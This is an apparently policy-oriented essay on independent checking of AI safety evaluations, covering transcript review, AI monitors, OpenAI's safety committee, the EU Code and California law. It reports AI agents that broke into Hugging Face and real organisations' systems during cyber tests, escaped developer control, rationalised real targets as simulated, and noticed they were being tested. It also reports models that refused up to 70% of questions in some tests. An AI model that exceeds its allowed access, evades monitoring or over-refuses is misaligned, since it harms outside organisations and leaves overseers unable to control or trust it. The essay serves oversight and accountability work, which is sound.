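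Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, as thezvi notes of Opus 4.6, so even a correctly graded score needs interpretation.

### The limits of human readers

Human readers are slow. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports 141,006 runs. At ten minutes per run, one person would need about 23,500 hours to read them, or roughly 13 years of full-time work. Ten minutes is optimistic for some runs, such as one in which the model scanned around 9,000 targets.

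Anthropic began the search on 23 July and published its findings a week later. Reading everything in that time would have taken nearly 600 people working 40 hours each. The company does not say who or what did the reading, but software almost certainly did most of it.

The search found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. They involved six runs, or one in every 23,501. Someone who read 48 runs a day would come across one such run about every 490 working days, or roughly every two years. Few people could stay alert for that long with nothing to find, so a human reader might well miss the run when it came.

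Experts also disagree, particularly about work that has no single correct answer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to verify, while people in real workplaces may not agree on whether someone has done a job well. Anthropic faced this problem when it assessed whether Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company's next threshold for automated research. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on impressions of the model and a staff survey. All 16 employees surveyed said the model could not do the job with current or near-future tools, but some thought it already could with a sufficiently powerful harness.

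Asking people is not automatically better than running a test. METR judged that a staff survey Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The respondents were also Anthropic employees, so the survey was not independent.

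Reviewers may also defer to the machine they are supposed to check. If an AI tool has already marked a transcript "no concern" and written a fluent summary, a busy reader will probably look for evidence that confirms the verdict. Deferring is most tempting when the model is more capable in the subject than the reader. A reviewer can reduce the problem by reaching a verdict before seeing the tool's, but this gives up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

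### Letting AI tools sort and people decide

The usual compromise is to have AI tools check everything and pass the suspicious cases to people. Anthropic monitors the AI agents working inside the company this way. Mint reports that a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to people. At ten minutes each, one person could read those 50 in a little over eight hours, but reading all 100,000 each week would take more than 400 full-time staff.

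The arrangement is practical, but people see only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and the tools select which ones. If a tool consistently misses some kind of misbehaviour, no example of it reaches a human. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents even though, as Mother Jones reports, they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

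People can catch some of the errors the tools miss by also reading transcripts at random, including ones the tools have passed. This works well for a grader's common mistakes but very poorly for rare, serious failures. If a grader is wrong 5% of the time, a careful reader of 100 random transcripts will almost certainly find an example. But a reader of 1,000 random runs from Anthropic's 141,006 would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six that mattered.

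For rare cases, it helps more to have a person think of the right question and a tool search for the answer. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments, had noticed them. Once OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for models that had reached the internet, it identified all three incidents by the day after it started looking. The transcripts had been there for months, but apparently nobody had thought to check them for this.

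OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also shows which claims this division of labour can support. To find out whether models had memorised the benchmark's problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published. A few confirmed examples are enough to show that each of the three models had seen some of the problems, so the human review supports that claim. An estimate of how many problems each model had seen would have depended almost entirely on the AI judges.

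### What a person adds

A second AI model, preferably from another company, could do part of the checking. If two graders each misjudge 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will misjudge only 1%. If they make the same errors, the second grader adds nothing. Models trained on similar material may well share mistakes. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took the 2026 date as evidence that the real computers it had reached were part of a simulation. Another model with a similarly outdated sense of the date might find that argument convincing. People can also miss the same errors as each other, as the three experts per problem at OpenAI did, but a person's mistakes are less likely to match a model's.

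An AI judge would not be accountable for its verdict, even if it were more accurate than a human reviewer. A developer that dislikes the verdict can change the judge's instructions, rerun it as often as it likes, and report only the last result. The judge has no memory of the earlier runs unless the developer provides it, and no reputation to lose. A human reviewer will notice if she gets the same request for the fifth time. She can refuse to sign and tell the board why, and the board can question her about her reasons and her ties to the company. If she was careless, she may lose her next contract.

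METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an independent human reviewer can do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it did both. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know whose judgement it is and how much of the evidence behind it they cannot see.

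Accountability also requires some independence from the developer. At Anthropic, an internal team reviewed and criticised the capabilities report for Opus 4.6, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, made the final decision. Others can hold these people responsible, but they all work for the company that wanted to release the model.

A reviewer's signature is also only as reliable as the checking behind it. A reviewer who has read 50 of 100,000 transcripts can vouch for the rest only as far as she has tested the tool that sorted them, for example by planting transcripts with known faults and counting how many it finds.

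## When do boards, companies and laws require an outside check?

A board of directors can hold back a model, but its members usually hear the test results from the managers who want to launch it. In the invented break-in test, a manager might show the board one slide with a score of 45% and a threshold of 50%. The slide would be accurate, but it might leave out the successes that the program wrongly rejected, the crashed runs and the step limit. A director would have to know a good deal about testing to ask about these omissions.

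Company law puts little pressure on directors to seek an outside check. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. But its courts expect directors to have some way of hearing about the dangers that matter most to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the complaint gave reason to believe that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Managers had seen positive tests for listeria, but the directors had apparently not heard about them. A board can generally meet this duty with regular reports from management, even if nobody outside the company checks them.

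In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, the jury watched video testimony from two former directors. Courthouse News reports that former board members said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. An expert on nonprofit governance also suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. This testimony helped Musk's case, but the board had complained about Altman's candour before Musk sued.

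### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, the month in which the safety researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its original members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five OpenAI technical staff (OpenAI, 2024), so six of the nine worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman's role on the committee could attract scrutiny.

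In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman had still been a member that summer, when OpenAI announced that Kolter was joining the board, but neither he nor the five employees were on the new list.

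OpenAI's reformed committee could, along with the full board, delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its information still came from inside the company. Under the 2024 terms, leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee talks regularly with OpenAI's safety and security teams. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would look for more opportunities for independent testing, but did not say that the testers would report to the committee.

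The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The corporation would be controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, subject to conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", which matters because OpenAI wrote the thresholds itself.

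Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

None of these conditions requires an outsider to check an evaluation. If management leaves something out of its papers, it is missing from the chair's copy too. The company must give the nonprofit the models, staff and other resources that it reasonably needs for its mission, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So the committee could have someone re-score the transcripts behind an important result, but the agreement doesn't require it to. California did provide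 for outside experts to review major transactions, such as a change in who controls the company. The attorney general may hire them at the nonprofit's expense.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model many other times. He said the company had not pushed back. Before that testimony, in October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found Kolter's testimony encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The lack of resistance could mean that managers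 respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked the company for a major sacrifice.

Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people to give out grants. The committee's members are part-time directors who can ask for more data but would struggle to analyse it without staff. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of people who work for the committee. The Foundation also has a financial stake in the company, which CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put at about 26%, then worth $130 billion. Not For Private Gain puts its value at close to $200 billion. The institution that can stop a launch therefore gains financially when a launch goes well, regardless of what its directors may lawfully consider.

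### What the committee may not have heard

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the hardest test of this arrangement so far. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's disclosures, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack followed that weekend. The company was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations.

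Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew any of this before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. The power to stop a release would not have helped, because the models were still in testing. On paper, the committee's approval right also covers how OpenAI develops models, but the company has not published how it defines a "safety and security" decision. The tests resumed ten days after the warning. A part-time committee could have intervened in that time only if an employee had thought the warning serious enough to pass on, and the responders evidently did not.

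The committee has since gained a member who knows the subject well, Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but OpenAI Foundation describes his role at the company as that of a non-voting observer. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. His appointment appears to satisfy another condition of the 2025 agreements, which requires a second director besides Kolter to serve only the nonprofit.

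In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Someone with these views and this background is more likely than most directors to notice what a briefing leaves out. But he asked the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which a seat on the committee does not provide.

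### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued both the Foundation and the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI also allegedly answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that every major laboratory faces the same problem (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes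 After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The suit, which relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, has not changed the committee's powers. No court had ruled on it when International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the claims. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, and the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state's request for an injunction matters most for outside checking, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it supervises its tests and could require an outside monitor.

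Bonta says he could not learn the full list of incidents, even though an attorney general has lawyers and the legal power to demand documents. If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, the committee may have the same problem. Its contract gives it better access, but it too can ask only about incidents it knows or suspects have happened.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has no committee with a published right to approve releases. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, as they did for Opus 4.6. The board supervises management, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors and can come to elect a majority. The trust can therefore change the board's membership, but that would be a slow way to address a doubtful test result a week before a launch.

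Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. It requires outside review of those reports only in certain circumstances, which depend largely on how capable the company's models have become. When Anthropic introduced the policy, it said that its existing models did not yet require such a review, although it was already trying the process out. By that account, it did not have to obtain METR's critical review of its February report.

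This kind of trigger has the same weakness as the Frontier Model Forum's advice to order heavier checks near a threshold, because Anthropic's own assessment of its models helps determine when an outside review is required. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A reviewer who finds the safeguards inadequate can still embarrass the company, but the finding no longer leads automatically to a pause.

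Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review the company's plan when a model reaches a level of ability that calls for more safeguards. The company may bring in outside testers, but it decides when to do so.

### A panel to verify AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a contract that, for commercial reasons, required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Previously, OpenAI's board could make the declaration alone. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

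OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports put at 20%, and under the 2025 terms the payments would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it for as long as possible, so neither could trust the other to judge.

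The companies revised their deal in April 2026. OpenAI's total payments are now capped, and they run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, which removed the main reason to have a panel.

Microsoft got an independent check because a premature declaration would have cost it money and it had the power to bargain. A mistaken "safe" verdict in a test for dangerous abilities would mostly harm members of the public, who have no contract with the developer. They will get a similar check only if a government requires it or the developer offers it.

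### The pledges of autumn 2026

Developers began to offer more after the summer's incidents. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and promised them employee-like access. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment.

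On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes and other outlets reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

The accord's three parts could address the board's problem if they worked together. An auditor who reports to a board committee gives directors information that does not pass through the managers responsible for the launch. An auditor who reports to those managers adds much less. What the auditor examines also matters, because an audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures. OpenAI could pass one by showing that staff ran every required test and the right person signed the result, even if the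 grader had rejected correct answers throughout.

On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of groups and the fact that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but argued that the terms fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI said the programme fulfilled its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which thezvi took as a sign that it was retreating from that pledge. Several safety researchers made a similar complaint in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

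The episode shows how easily a voluntary promise can change. Altman made a broad commitment, OpenAI signed a differently worded one 17 days later, and the company could then choose which to measure itself against. Still, Altman's pledge and the November agreements are only two months apart, and a pilot may well grow. The first assessments are at least usefully focused on models during training and internal use, the stage at which the attack on Hugging Face began.

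### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act does not require an outside evaluator. However, developers may sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply, and signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before they put it on the market, in addition to running their own tests.

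The Code has two exceptions. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed. It may also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable, since few groups can do this work and not every small update needs a new inspection. But with the first exception, here too the developer is the first to judge whether the new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

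The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A company that refuses to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act but can try to show its compliance another way.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, which could be not at all. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before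 the bill passed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and to summarise its compliance with the EU Code. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. On outside checks, it commits OpenAI to very little: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That sentence satisfies SB 53, which requires a company to describe its approach to outside checks, but not the EU Code, under which a signatory must use an outside evaluator unless one of the two exceptions applies.

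OpenAI also has an older, voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared it with the newer document and found that the voluntary policy has stronger commitments. It provides for third parties to run evaluations and stress-test safeguards, and it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the newer document mostly does not. Breaking the newer one can lead to penalties under SB 53. OpenAI says that the newer document sets out how it meets baseline legal requirements and that the older one goes beyond them. This is a fair description, but it also suggests a drawback of fining companies for breaking their own published frameworks. The more a company promises, the more it can be liable for, so its lawyers have a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

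In 2024 OpenAI said that the committee would approve its integrated safety framework, but under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company presents material updates to the committee "for oversight", and its legal department runs the process. Approval and oversight may have the same effect in practice because the committee can intervene, but only approval guarantees that a change can't take effect without the committee's consent.

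As introduced in 2025, two California bills would have regulated outside reviewers without requiring developers to have an evaluation checked. SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it would also have tempted them to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct.

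OpenAI's agreement with California is binding in that either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement protects the committee's authority to demand more evidence, but it does not require the committee to obtain any from outside.

Voluntary promises may also have more legal force than they appear to. California's case argues in part that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled its customers. If a court agrees, a company that advertises independent checks but does not carry them out could face a similar claim, even if it promised them voluntarily.

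### Delay, cost and false comfort

Developers' most practical objection to compulsory checks is delay. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI involves six people for four months. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. A four-month review of Sol that started in June would still have been running when Astra came out. A company that waited for such a review would lose customers to competitors that didn't, and those competitors might be less careful.

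That is a good argument against requiring the longest kind of review for every release, but a much weaker one against a short review. At ten minutes per transcript, one person could re-score all 200 attempts in the invented break-in test in about 33 hours, less than a working week. Embedded evaluators can start longer work during training, so that most of it is complete when the company wants to launch. Some delay will remain, because a check that could never delay a launch would have no influence on it. Kolter says his committee has delayed several models, and OpenAI remained one of the leading developers.

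Cost is less of a problem for the largest companies. Six people working for four months amounts to two person-years, which is small for a company that trains models like Astra. The same work could be a serious burden for a start-up, and legislators have partly dealt with this by limiting laws such as SB 53 to companies with high revenue. The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix with money, at least quickly.

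The objection that a check gives false comfort is more serious, because it applies even if the check is quick and free. Directors may stop asking their own questions once they hear that an independent expert has reviewed a result. Delaware law gives them little reason to continue, since it protects them when they rely on management or on a carefully chosen expert.

An outside review could do harm if it is weak and makes directors complacent. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer's tests wrongly pass 20 out of every 100 dangerous models, and directors who ask good questions catch a quarter of those mistakes. Then 15 dangerous models get through. If an outside reviewer catches half of the mistakes but the directors become complacent and catch none, 10 get through, so the review still helps. If the reviewer only skims the developer's report and catches a fifth of the mistakes, and the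 directors again catch none, 16 get through, which is slightly worse than having no reviewer. With the better reviewer and directors who keep asking good questions, seven or eight get through, provided the two do not tend to miss the same mistakes.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a law or policy should specify how deep the check must go, because requiring only "independent review" could backfire. A board's safety committee could also meet whoever checked the evaluation without management in the room, as audit committees of listed companies do with their outside auditors, and ask what the reviewer wanted to see but was not shown.

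## Who can do the checking?

The people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it, so a board that wants a more distant reviewer often has to accept one who knows less. Five things matter when choosing a reviewer. Competence is skill at finding faults in AI tests, and knowledge of the system is familiarity with the model and test harness being reviewed. Distance is how little the reviewer gains from either confirming or rejecting the results. Capacity is staff and time. Legal standing covers whether the reviewer can demand records and whether the law protects someone who publishes an unwelcome finding.

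| Reviewer | Competence | Knowledge of the system | Distance | Capacity | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | High | High | Low | Whatever management funds | Management decides what it sees |
| Internal audit | Strong on procedures, weaker on AI tests | Moderate | Moderate, if it reports to the board | Whatever the board funds | The board can order staff to cooperate |
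| Nonprofit evaluator | High | Depends on the developer | Fairly high | Very small | Contract only |
| Commercial firm | Varies widely | Depends on the developer | Low if the developer pays | Can grow quickly | Contract only |
| Government institute | High, especially on weapons and cyberattacks | Depends on the developer | High from the developer, lower from politics | Moderate | Voluntary access in the UK and US |
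| Individual academics | High in their own fields | Usually public models only | High | Small | Little protection |
| Rival developer | Very high | Low | Gains if the model looks bad | Large | Whatever the two companies agree |

### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities, and another team criticises the company's safety arguments. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a member of the Frontier Red Team launching a thousand copies of an AI program, each instructed to break into a computer or website. The team's leader, Logan Graham, also has to work out when a model is too dangerous to release, so his team can't be an independent check on its own results.

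Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team comes closer. In 2025, it and METR each reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic, both saw evidence that was not in the report, and both accepted its estimate of the risk while doubting some of the arguments. The internal team could presumably have checked the figure for training computation that METR had to take on trust. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the internal team would have published a much harsher verdict. Both teams also commented through several rounds of revision, which probably improved the report but meant that each was partly judging arguments it had helped to shape.

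Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reads reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide. The group can question the people who ran a test, but it works mainly from their reports. It can therefore notice a weak argument more easily than it can notice a grader that rejected correct answers.

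Internal auditors check procedures, and in a well-run company their head reports to the board, not to the managers they examine. The EU's Code of Practice names a head of internal audit as one person who could assure a board that the company manages AI risk adequately. This role still exists mostly in theory, since the large developers have not published an internal audit of a dangerous-capability test. Such auditors could have asked whether OpenAI's 27 June warning about suspicious agents reached the Safety and Security Committee.

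### Nonprofit and commercial evaluators

METR's access has grown a great deal in a year. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that these answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch). METR's access at OpenAI under the November agreements is narrower. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, but the first phase covers only the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

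Apollo Research specialises in whether models deceive their developers, but it had little time to examine Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model in early February. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour, but the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

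The line between nonprofit and commercial work is also less clear than the table suggests. CNBC groups Apollo with METR and Transluce among small evaluators that mostly operate as nonprofits, but Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) advertises Watcher, a product companies can use to monitor their programming agents. The update also describes tests of current models as the scheming team's "second priority", behind research on whether future models will scheme. A developer that relies on Apollo for routine testing may therefore be competing with Apollo's own research for staff.

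Among commercial firms, Accenture has the closest access. Faculty, its specialist AI business, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026, and Anthropic pays it directly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Faculty's staff will have employee-like access. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

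A firm that supplies the test would also be reviewing its own work. An investigation of Claude's three break-ins at real organisations, for example, would have to examine the work of Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which ran the test environments.

### Governments

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists both institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers it has worked with. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints and the versions it was considering for launch. Testers with this access can measure what a model does and whether it changed late in training. To check whether the developer scored its own tests correctly, they also need the developer's transcripts.

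In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues consider who should design tests, a slightly different question from who should review them. They favour public bodies for work that needs secrecy, classified information and strong independence from developers. Testing whether an AI model can help with biological weapons may need all three, although they point out that much of this work needs no security clearance. They expect private groups to be quicker and more willing to experiment. They also cite a study by Stein and colleagues of nine auditing systems in other industries, which found that governments were more involved where the risk was high and the information sensitive.

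Secrecy is a practical concern for small organisations. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. But an evaluator with details of an unreleased model is an attractive target, and a government agency usually has access to much better security.

Government has its own interests, though. CNBC reports that President Trump was unwilling to impede the industry's growth. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* adds that senior officials had reportedly discussed taking equity stakes in the largest AI companies, which would give the government a financial interest in the results its institute checks. Trump's June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary system of evaluation and early access. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, and Founders Pledge describes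 it as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over the most advanced AI.

As a middle course, government could license private reviewers. In July, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes licensed "independent verification organizations", and in September California's governor signed two related bills. One creates a framework for such organisations and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors, much as SB 813 and AB 1405 had proposed. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom devised the idea, argues that without government oversight reviewers would approve whatever kept their clients happy. Fathom is not neutral, since it helped draft the federal bill, but the worry is reasonable. A licence can establish that a reviewer is competent, but it would not by itself require a developer to open its records.

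### Academics and rivals

Academics usually work from outside the AI companies. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a team that tested claims in Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself*, which treats Claude's growing success on open-ended problems as progress towards self-improvement. The team gave AI agents research problems and had experts judge the work. One reviewer found the agents' experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The team could not use this method to check Anthropic's claim that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, because checking it requires Anthropic's records.

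The academics disclosed that some of them had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself, and wrote that there was no "unbiased" way to run such tests. Nine of eleven had also expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but they never did. An academic with no money at stake may still have a reputation to protect, and stating expectations in advance at least lets readers see which way a bias might run.

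Academics also have weak legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop at which the researcher Deb Raji said auditors lacked protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger, of the Hacking Policy Council, explained that existing law covers tests of software security but does not clearly cover tests for bias or harmful output. A researcher at a small university may decide not to publish a finding because of the risk of a lawsuit.

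A rival developer has plenty of skill and computing power. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that customers encounter, so the testers could see more of how the models themselves behaved. But each company tested public models through the other's public API and could not inspect the other's training data, earlier checkpoints or internal test records.

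When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests for false statements, which reduced errors but made the models less useful. Anthropic gains when a competitor looks bad, so its praise of o3 is more convincing than its criticism of the other two models. The tests may also have disadvantaged the other company's models, because each company developed its tests while working with its own models. Two companies that test each other could also be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment in return.

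The exchange also depended on commercial goodwill. Before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

### The people who know enough

Someone who has trained large models knows which settings lower a score and which records to ask for. Few people have learned this outside an AI developer. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she left in 2022 and founded METR, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI nonprofit's board. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a technology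 adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

People also move from evaluators to developers. Tomek Korbak worked at the UK's AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo before both joined OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that they believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever side is right, a reviewer who hopes to work at a developer has a reason to avoid antagonizing it.

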